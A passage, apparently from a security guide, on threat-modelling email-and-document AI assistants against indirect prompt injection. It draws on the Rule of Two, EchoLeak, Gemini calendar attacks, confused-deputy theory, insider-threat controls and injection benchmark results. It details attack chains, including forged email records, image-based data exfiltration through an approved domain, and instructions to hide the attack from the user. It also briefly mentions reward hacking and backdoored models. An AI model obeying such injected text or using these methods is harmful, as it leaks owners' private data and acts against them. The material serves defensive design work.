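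Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. Under the rule, as quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Email-Bot has all three, so the rule requires supervision or some reliable form of validation, as yeasy explains in the online Chinese-language guide *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*.

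The third property in the Rule of Two includes changing state, so the rule covers the deleted files that the trifecta misses. But its diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which overstates the protection. An assistant that reads strangers' email and the owner's private mail, but can only answer her, has two properties and can still tell her to pay a false invoice. An assistant that reads web pages and posts on her public social media account, with no access to private data, also has two, and a hostile page could make it post something that loses her a job. The rule itself is worded more cautiously than the diagram, as a way to avoid only the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

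Testing each session separately leaves another gap. An assistant could read a hostile page in the morning and save a note about it, then use private data and send email in a new session that afternoon. Both sessions would pass the test if the designer forgot to count the saved note as untrustworthy input.

### False data without instructions

In the attacks described so far, outside text contains instructions for the assistant. Choi and colleagues describe agent data injection, an attack that contains no instructions. The assistant keeps working on the owner's task but uses data that an attacker has forged.

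An assistant typically receives an email as a record with labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, while the sender controls the subject and body. An attacker can write a body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with a trusted colleague's address in the fake record's sender field. The model may then read the attacker's single email as two, the second apparently from the colleague. If it does, and the owner has asked the assistant to do whatever her colleague suggests, the assistant will follow the attacker's instructions.

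The same technique works on web pages. Some assistants receive a page as a list of its text and buttons, each with a number. An attacker can post a product review containing a line that looks like a button for reading more but has the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the owner asks for a summary of the reviews, the assistant tries to open the rest of them and instead buys the product. Choi and colleagues confirmed that three web-browsing assistants, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, were vulnerable to such misdirected clicks.

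In simulated messaging, banking and travel tasks, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts with forged data, but only 0.2% of 935 attempts with planted instructions. The model had no defences beyond its own training. The attempts with planted instructions came from an existing set of tests, so some of the gap may reflect the model's training against familiar attacks. Even so, a designer who tests only with planted instructions could greatly underestimate the risk from forged data.

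These attacks require two changes to the mapping. The designer should record who can write to each field of a source, because the sender's address and the body of one email have different authors. For each pair, the designer should also check both whether outside text could start an unwanted action and whether it could supply a false name, number or address to an action the owner did request.

### EchoLeak

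In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organization's email, files and chats. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account in the organization and cannot talk to Copilot, but can email someone who sometimes uses it.

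Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the researchers found an outgoing channel from Copilot, even though it could not send email by itself and only employees could use it.

1. The attacker sends an email without attachments. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected prompts, but the email never mentions AI and reads as if its instructions were for the human recipient, so the classifier lets it through.
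2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each one. Different questions could then match different sections.
3. The instructions direct the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server.
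4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter doesn't recognize a less common way of writing them. At this stage, the attacker would get the data if the employee clicked the link.
5. The researchers have the model present the address as an image instead. Browsers load images automatically, so nobody has to click.
6. Microsoft's page allows the browser to load images only from approved domains. One of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address given to it, and the service passes the request, with the data, to the attacker's server.

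The email also says that, for compliance reasons, the answer should not mention it. The employee sees at most a broken image and has no sign that a stranger's email was involved.

The source was email, and the only sink in Copilot's design was the answer to the employee, but the software that displayed the answer turned it into a web request. Designers therefore have to consider what happens to an answer after the model writes it. If the interface loads images, any source that can influence the answer can also cause a web request, even if the assistant has no browsing tool.

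Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind that criminals could use. On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another instance of the trifecta. Both descriptions are defensible, because the general method was familiar but most earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to hostile material or could steal only certain data. The term "zero-click" is accurate, although the employee still had to ask Copilot something.

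Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made Deep Research search the inbox for sensitive information and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and security software might have no record of it. A designer should note which machine carries out the action for each sink, because that machine may hold the only record. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, and the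 paper reports no evidence of a campaign against the public.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi and colleagues studied Gemini-based assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, and ran all their experiments on their own accounts. They assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address and has a laptop, but has no special knowledge of machine learning. In most of the attacks, the attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, though email subjects and the names of shared documents can also carry the instructions.

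The attack begins only when the owner asks Gemini about her upcoming events. Gemini passes the request to its calendar component, which returns the list of events, including the hostile title. Google had designed the system so that one component could not start another, such as the one that controls the owner's home. But the calendar component's output goes to the central model, which can start any component. The title contains an instruction for the central model to act only after the owner says something like "thanks". When she thanked Gemini for reading out her schedule, it opened the windows of her apartment.

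The researchers used two invitations to steal meeting details. The first made Gemini add a web address, disguised as a source, that contained the names of the owner's events to its answer. The second made Gemini open that address when the owner thanked it, and the researchers received the titles of six meetings. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other applications, and one invitation made it join a Zoom call and send live video of the owner.

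The paper rates 14 such scenarios by combining impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the scores for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The ratings below are sorted by kind of harm.

| Risk rating | Data leaves | Something changes | The answer does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Live video, stolen emails, a worm that spreads by email | Opened windows | |
| Very high | Stolen meeting details | | Phishing |
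| High | The owner's location | Boiler, lights | Abusive messages |
| Medium | | Deleted or added events, a downloaded file | Spam |
| Low | | | Disinformation |

A designer who used the trifecta would identify the five scenarios in which data leaves. Using the Rule of Two would add the five in which something changes. The other four are possible for an assistant that can only read and answer. They include phishing, which is rated very high.

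Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or above. The paper's abstract gives 73%, probably because its table lists the two ways of delivering the video attack separately. Two of the scenarios rest on weaker evidence than the others. The researchers took the disinformation attack, which works through Gemini's saved memory, from an earlier demonstration by someone else, and they described how a worm could work but did not build one.

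The likelihood score needs more caution because it describes how easy an attack is to attempt. It is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. By the paper's description, a typical attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement. The average is 15 / 6 = 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". None of the six factors measures how often Gemini does what the hostile title says. In its account of the video attack, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the title takes effect when the user asks about calendar events, but that this "isn't guaranteed".

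The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection. The paper also gives much lower risk ratings for an assistant with suitable defences. These ratings are the researchers' estimates of the skill and time an attacker would then need, which they did not check by repeating the attacks.

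### The example assistant's 20 pairs

The example assistant can read the owner's private mail and files whenever it is working. Its interface displays answers as plain text, without images or clickable links, so an answer cannot cause a web request as one did in Copilot. Only the owner can install components, and she trusts the makers of those she has. The table gives one possible harm for each pair.

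| | Send an email | Fetch an address | Change a file | Write to memory | Answer the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email** | Forwards a bank statement to a stranger | Puts a password-reset code in a web address | Replaces a supplier's account number | Saves a stranger as a trusted contact | Reports a false urgent payment |
| **Invitation** | Sends the week's schedule to the organizer | Opens a page that records the owner's location | Adds a false stop to a travel plan | Saves a false rule about accepting meetings | Says that a real meeting is off |
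| **Document** | Sends a confidential draft to an outside "reviewer" | Puts text from another file in a web address | Alters figures in a budget | Saves the author's firm as the preferred supplier | Leaves a harmful clause out of a summary |
| **Web page** | Recommends a fraudulent shop to the owner's contacts | Moves on to a page chosen by the attacker, with private search terms in the address | Adds a hostile line to a settings file | Saves a false address for the owner's bank | Recommends a product because of forged reviews |

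Some of these harms, such as the false travel stop, don't require private data, and several don't require a malicious instruction in the imported content. Forged records could lead to the altered account number or the false payment even when the assistant does exactly the task its owner set.

The pairs in the last column are the hardest to remove because the owner reads email through the assistant to learn what strangers have written, so their words have to shape its answer. The assistant could still tell her who made each claim. For example, instead of "your supplier's bank details have changed", it could say "an email from an unfamiliar address says that your supplier's bank details have changed".

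The 20 pairs cover only direct routes, which attackers can chain together. An email might make the assistant fetch a web page, and that page might then make it change a file, even though the designer had prevented email from affecting files. Writing to memory allows even longer chains. A designer who wants to keep a source from reaching a certain sink therefore has to check every route between them, including those that pass through another source.

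## Which reasoning about insiders and outsiders still applies

Organizations developed standard controls against people who misuse legitimate access, from background checks to limits on payments, long before AI assistants existed. Before borrowing these controls, a designer has to work out who the insider is when the owner is honest, the attacker has no account and the assistant acts between them.

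### Insiders, outsiders and the assistant

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them. An outsider is someone without legitimate access. SEI, the Carnegie Mellon University institute that houses the CERT security group, defines insider threat to include people who use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in ways that harm the organization.

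A malicious insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance. CISA divides careless insiders into negligent ones, who know the rules and ignore them, and accidental ones, who make mistakes such as mistyping an email address. Besides malicious and careless insiders, practitioners often include compromised insiders, whose accounts an outside attacker has taken over. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust who uses these three categories. CISA's page has no category for compromised insiders, and it lists opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident.

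In the example of the forwarded bank statement, the attacker is an outsider. He may be an insider elsewhere in the owner's life. For example, a colleague who knows her current projects can write an email that her assistant is more likely to retrieve. The owner is an insider with no ill intent, and she wasn't careless, since summarizing strangers' mail is one of the reasons she has the assistant.

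An outsider who influences the assistant gains an insider's access. This most resembles a compromised account, except that the attacker never holds the owner's credentials and can act only through the assistant. He is limited to what the assistant can do, but he is also harder to remove because there is no stolen password to change.

Whether the assistant itself counts as an insider depends on the definition. CISA's definition covers only people, while an expert quoted by Security Magazine includes machine accounts and AI agents. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

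### Hardy's confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who has no right to it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing file. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing file.

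None of the obvious fixes works. If the compiler could not write outside the customer's directory, it would block customers who had good reasons to do so. The engineers couldn't have programmed it to avoid the compiler's directory, because that directory had no name when they wrote the code, and somebody with legitimate access might want output there. Forbidding the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence.

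Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two, and things other than files also required permission.

His remedy was to use capabilities, so that each request carries the permission it needs. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the output there.

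An email address in a stranger's message is like the file name the customer typed. It does harm only when the assistant uses the owner's authority to act on it. With capabilities, an owner who asks for a reply to Anna could permit the assistant to send one message to her, and nothing in her email could extend that permission to another recipient.

This is harder to do in an assistant than in a compiler. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging notes, so its programmers knew which authority each piece should use. A language model often cannot tell whether a request came from its owner or from an email, so ordinary software has to issue the permissions, preferably before the model reads anything from outside. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found no agent framework that follows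 this discipline from end to end. They also warn that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much.

### Whose permission to check

Recent papers use Hardy's term differently. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, require that the user lack the permission. If R is the set of permitted pairs, their condition for a confused deputy attack is:

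(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

In one example, an employee asks her company's agent for everyone's salaries. She has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers her.

A single-owner assistant works with its owner's permissions, so checking those permissions can't distinguish her requests from a stranger's. If the assistant tries to forward her bank statement, the check succeeds whichever of them prompted it.

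The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) requires only that injected content lead an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) similarly describes a privileged component that misuses its authority because of attacker-controlled input. Both definitions cover the bank statement.

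Hardy's story fits all of these definitions because the customer who ran the compiler also chose the billing file. With an assistant, the logged-in user may not be the person who chose the action. The formula describes the attack correctly if we put the email's author in the user's place, since that stranger has no right to the statement but the assistant does. Checking the user's identity or permissions can't stop the attack because the email's author chose the action.

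Siu and colleagues do cover this attack, under the name indirect prompt injection. They require that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. If the owner asks for help with a recipe, its instruction to bake at 350°F is legitimate even though a stranger wrote it. But if the owner asks for a summary and an email contains an instruction to send customer data to an outside address, that instruction is not legitimate.

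The second condition misses some attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a recipe page tells a shopping assistant which payment card to use. The paper classifies this as a security violation, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But its formal rule accepts an outside instruction whenever the action serves the task, so it would allow this one. The classification seems right and the rule too loose, because an owner can need a purchase without giving the recipe's author any say in how she pays.

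### Login, screening, deterrence and training

Logins and network perimeters still stop strangers from giving the assistant orders directly, but they don't stop instructions in an email that the owner asks the assistant to read. Surapani and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service pays because it receives a valid credential, which verifies who is calling, and it can't tell that an email prompted the call.

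Employers screen people before hiring them. There is no reason to screen the assistant's owner, but she can choose a model that has done well in tests. Mellafe Zuvic reports on 27 models that received injected text presenting an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. The choice of model clearly matters, but a good score is weaker evidence than a good reference for an employee, because an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it works on that model.

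Deterrence mostly fails here because it depends on someone fearing the consequences. The stranger may be anonymous and in another country, the assistant has no job to lose, and the owner did nothing wrong.

Training helps in part. *Malicious Insider Threats* suggests better training or procedures to prevent honest mistakes, and better engagement with workers to prevent negligence. Teaching an assistant's owner to avoid suspicious links does little if the assistant opens the email first. It is more useful to teach her to check any change of bank details with the supplier, even when her own assistant tells her about it.

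Developers can also use safety training to teach the model to refuse. OpenAI reports that such refusals stop most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets through ChatGPT. Surapani and colleagues consider this training a worthwhile first filter, but they don't rely on it for the final decision about an action because it doesn't guarantee compliance, only makes it likely.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and outgoing data

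Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. It still works well for assistants because the limit applies regardless of who chose the action. If an owner wants only summaries, they can use an assistant that has no tool for sending mail, so no email it reads can make it send mail.

Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at several levels: which tools are available, whether the current step needs one, what recipient or amount the model fills in, how much data comes back, and what access passes to a helper agent. Much software applies it only at the first level. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments). All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.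 An agent that may issue refunds could therefore send one to an attacker's account.

Dantuluri and Sundi tested narrower credentials in 2,000 random scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked helper agent could reach all 8,100 with a broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with one limited to its task. The size of this reduction depends on how small they made the tasks, and they work for a company that sells a product built on the same principles. They also make the persuasive general point that when credentials are limited this way, the damage depends on the task and doesn't grow as more tools and files are connected.

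But personal assistants often get broad tasks. "Deal with my inbox" could require reading any message and writing to anyone. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their system blocks confused deputies, but by their definition a confused deputy is authorized to do what it does. An authorization check catches the misuse only if the permission granted is narrow enough to exclude it. If the owner authorizes "a payment to the plumber" and the assistant takes the account number from a forged email, the check needs the plumber's real account number to detect the mismatch.

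Restricting the assistant's access to each tool also doesn't limit what it can infer by combining information from several tools. Surapani and colleagues point out that a personal assistant with access to calendar, location, email and contacts may infer relationships that none of these reveals alone. A stranger who gets the assistant to include such an inference in an outgoing message may learn more than from any single document.

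Separation of duties requires two people for a sensitive act, as when one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. A dishonest clerk then has to recruit a colleague and risk exposure. An assistant gains this protection only if the second check relies on independent information. Two copies of the same model reading the same email may both accept a false claim in it, with no extra work by the attacker. Ordinary software that checks payments against a list of known suppliers would be a better second check, as would a bank employee who phones the owner. A single owner usually has no second clerk and ends up approving actions herself, so separation of duties only partly applies.

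Companies also scan outgoing messages and uploads for confidential material. This still works well against data theft, because stolen data has to leave by some route, whatever caused the theft. OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to try another way. Such controls have to cover every route to work. In EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service on an approved domain. Like the lethal trifecta, controls on outgoing data address only theft.

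### Monitoring and revocation

Monitoring for unusual behaviour compares what an account is doing with what it normally does. This is difficult even with people, because insiders are authorized users who are mostly doing their jobs. A security executive quoted by SecureWorld describes it as finding "needles in boxes of needles". An assistant's normal behaviour is also less regular than most employees', because it might book a flight one day and reorganize a folder the next.

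Chu describes attacks that may leave nothing unusual to find. In one, a document corrupts the assistant's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In others, each action is permitted but the combination causes harm, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email.

It is probably better to compare the assistant's actions with the owner's current request than with the account's history. Even if she forwards messages every day, forwarding one is out of place in a session where she asked only for a summary. The comparison has to happen before the assistant acts, because a sent email can't be retrieved. Records are still useful for investigation if they show what imported content was in the context before each action, since investigators could wrongly blame the owner if the log lists only her account.

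Revoking access shuts out an attacker who has stolen a password, but it doesn't stop one who has only sent an email, because he has no access to revoke. The owner can revoke the assistant's access instead. This is a sensible emergency measure that stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from working. The hostile email is still in the mailbox, and the assistant may have saved a note from it in memory. If the owner restores access without removing both, the attack can resume.

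Surapani and colleagues recommend distinguishing a suspended agent from a retired one, so that the records survive for an investigation. They also point out that a credential can remain valid after its task is finished. Revocation depends on someone noticing a problem, so permission that ends with the task also protects an owner who hasn't noticed one.

### The customer-service comparison

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The worker's employer wants refunds given for the right reasons, but some customers lie or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it also uses software that limits how much a customer can receive and flags possible phishing. OpenAI advises developers to ask which controls would apply to a human in a similar position, and to apply the same ones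 to the agent.

This is good advice because it assumes that deception will sometimes succeed and puts the limits where the deceived worker can't remove them. It also helps developers who know nothing about language models find sensible controls.

A personal assistant differs from a customer-service worker in several ways. The worker knows that the person asking for a refund is a customer, but an assistant may mistake a sentence in an email for its owner's request. It is then wrong about who is speaking, not just about whether a claim is true. A company can also define the worker's job in advance and set a limit on acceptable losses. An assistant's job changes with each request, and its owner would not accept any daily allowance for leaked medical letters.

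An attack on an assistant is also easier to repeat than a fraud against a clerk. A story that fools one clerk may fail on the next, who may be more suspicious or may have heard about it from a colleague. Many owners use the same model, so a text that works when an attacker tests it on their own account has a fair chance of working on other owners' accounts. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human, though it adds that using such a model isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

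### Secrecy and integrity

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a set of rules to protect military secrets. A program may not read data above its own level of secrecy, and it may not write to a lower level. The second rule exists because an honest person with clearance might run a program that copies secret files for someone else. Bell and LaPadula therefore already separated trust in the user from trust in the software that acts for her.

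Kenneth Biba reversed the secrecy rules to protect integrity, which means keeping data and actions free of untrustworthy influence. Under his strict rule, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Applied to an assistant, the secrecy rules limit where the owner's private information may go, while Biba's limit what a stranger's words may affect.

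A single scale of trust can't do both jobs, because an item can be private and untrustworthy at once.

| | Written by the owner | Written by a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Her diary | An email sent to her |
| **Public** | Her published blog post | A product review |

The assistant should label the stranger's email as both private and untrustworthy, because it may obey instructions in an email it labels only as private and may publicly quote one it labels only as untrustworthy.

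Taken literally, Biba's strict rule would forbid a trusted assistant from reading strangers' mail. A variant called the low-water-mark policy lets a program read such material but then lowers the program's integrity level to match. An assistant that opened a stranger's email would lose permission to send messages or change important files for the rest of the session. Several newer systems for AI agents enforce similar rules.

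The secrecy rule alone would let a hostile email make the assistant delete files or put a false appointment in the calendar, because neither action leaks anything. The integrity rule alone would stop a stranger's email from causing the assistant to send any message, including one with stolen data, but it doesn't cover leaks that involve no stranger. For example, if the owner asks for a restaurant near her clinic, the assistant might include her diagnosis in a web search without being told to.

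Owners also need exceptions to the integrity rule, because tasks such as following links and scheduling meetings depend on what strangers write. Even when a designer lets an untrusted page supply an address, the secrecy rule keeps private information out of that address.

### A model that misbehaves by itself

An assistant can also do things its owner didn't ask for even when no one is attacking it. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the assistant adds a new skillet to the shopping cart. They call this task drift, because no outside source commanded the purchase. But if the recipe's author had mentioned the pan to get shopping assistants to buy it, the same purchase would result from an attack.

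Some causes are in the model itself. Surapani and colleagues cite research on reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the measure its developers used in training while defeating their purpose. They take this as a reason to have software outside the model make decisions about permission. An attacker may also have tampered with the model before the owner installed it, so that a certain phrase sets off a harmful action.

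A bad idea that starts in the model is a different threat from indirect prompt injection and needs its own entry in a threat model. Filters for imported content won't stop it, and a record of who wrote each email won't reveal its source. Testing the model before use matters more here because the threat comes from the model's own tendencies.

The limits on actions still apply in part. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a check on the account receiving a payment works the same way whether the payment request came from an injected email or a sabotaged model. The check cannot detect the sabotage, and it doesn't cover the model's replies to the user. An owner with tight limits on every tool could still get bad advice from a faulty model and act on it herself.

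## Estimating how often an attack would succeed

A map of sources and sinks shows what an attack could do, but a designer also needs to estimate how often one would work. Researchers report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ widely for the same model. In one large competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

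### A competition with 464 attackers

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published the results of that competition in March 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it over three weeks with help from several AI developers and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate by model ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Four scenarios came from a trial round that the organizers left out of the final results, so some counts refer to 37.)

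The organizers stopped each simulated conversation just after the assistant had fetched outside content, and left a gap in that content for the attacker's text. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

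An attack also had to stay hidden. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, set out to test whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing. Users tend to read only the final answer rather than search a long log of tool calls. In most scenarios, an attempt therefore succeeded only if a program confirmed that the assistant had taken the harmful action and a language model found no sign of it in the reply to the user.

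Because of this rule, the published rates are lower than the rates of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action in only 23.7% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An owner is better off knowing that her assistant has just sent her bank statement to a stranger, but knowing doesn't get the statement back. For actions that nobody can undo, the relevant figure is therefore the higher one, which counts every harmful action whether or not it was concealed.

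Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, meaning how often one planted text succeeds against a model within a single reply. Their attackers could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call to aim for, whereas a stranger writing to somebody's assistant would usually have to guess both. The organizers also asked vendors to switch off their filters and disabled step-by-step reasoning in most models.

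These rates may not be an upper bound for every owner, though. They average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and a few skilled participants probably had a disproportionate effect on them. An owner targeted by one of those experts could face a higher rate, even if the expert knew less about her assistant. The competition also left out attacks that develop over several replies. Dziemian and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

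Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers didn't run out of ideas during the competition. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organizers also reran 2,679 successful texts on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model an owner uses would therefore do well to practise on the most resistant one.

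### Figures for newer models

Developers have replaced most of those 13 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from a later round of attacks. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

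Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, but ran its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. This difference would tend to favour the competitors, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides third-party test results for new models. The company uses its own benchmarks and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In December 2026, iAfrica, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, published the tracker's success rates for injection within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, had the highest at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

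Replacing Nemotron with Argon would cut this rate by a factor of about 40, and few other changes to an assistant could match that. But the published figures don't show whether Argon, at 2.3%, is more vulnerable than Opus 5, at 2.0%. Gray Swan refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, while Anthropic used a set from the first quarter of 2026, so the two rates may have been measured with different attacks.

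The measured success rate of a single attempt can differ more than ninefold for the same model, depending on which attacks are tested. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, which counted every participant's failed attempts. The rate was 2.5% when the organizers reran only texts that had already beaten some model. It was 4.7% in an earlier Gray Swan test of "very strong" attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

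The newest or most capable model isn't necessarily the safest. Among the competition's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation between scores on a test of scientific reasoning and the attack success rate (r = −0.31), which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

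### How much the surface and the safeguards matter

A surface is a setting, such as a web browser or a code repository, in which a model encounters outside content. Anthropic tested three surfaces separately. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that reason before they answer.

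| Surface | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Web browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

In the first two rows, the safeguards are probes that inspect what the tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both checks.

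Good results on one surface don't guarantee good results on another. Without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browser attempts. Reasoning before answering reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). A designer should look for a figure measured on the surface and with the settings the assistant will use.

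The competition's tool-use category, which included the email scenario, is the closest match for an assistant that handles mail and documents. Attackers succeeded in 4.82% of attempts in that category, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training data. If so, a model may resist attacks better on familiar-looking work than in an owner's unusual set-up.

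A single success rate also doesn't show where an attack stopped. In 950 runs with five models, Wang and Zhang tracked whether the model received a marked string, whether the string persisted, whether it was passed on, and whether the model acted on it. Every model received the string, and the models differed only at later stages. Two assistants with the same final rate could therefore need different fixes.

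### Repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Opus 5, a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts should be 1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0%. Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for other models.

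| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
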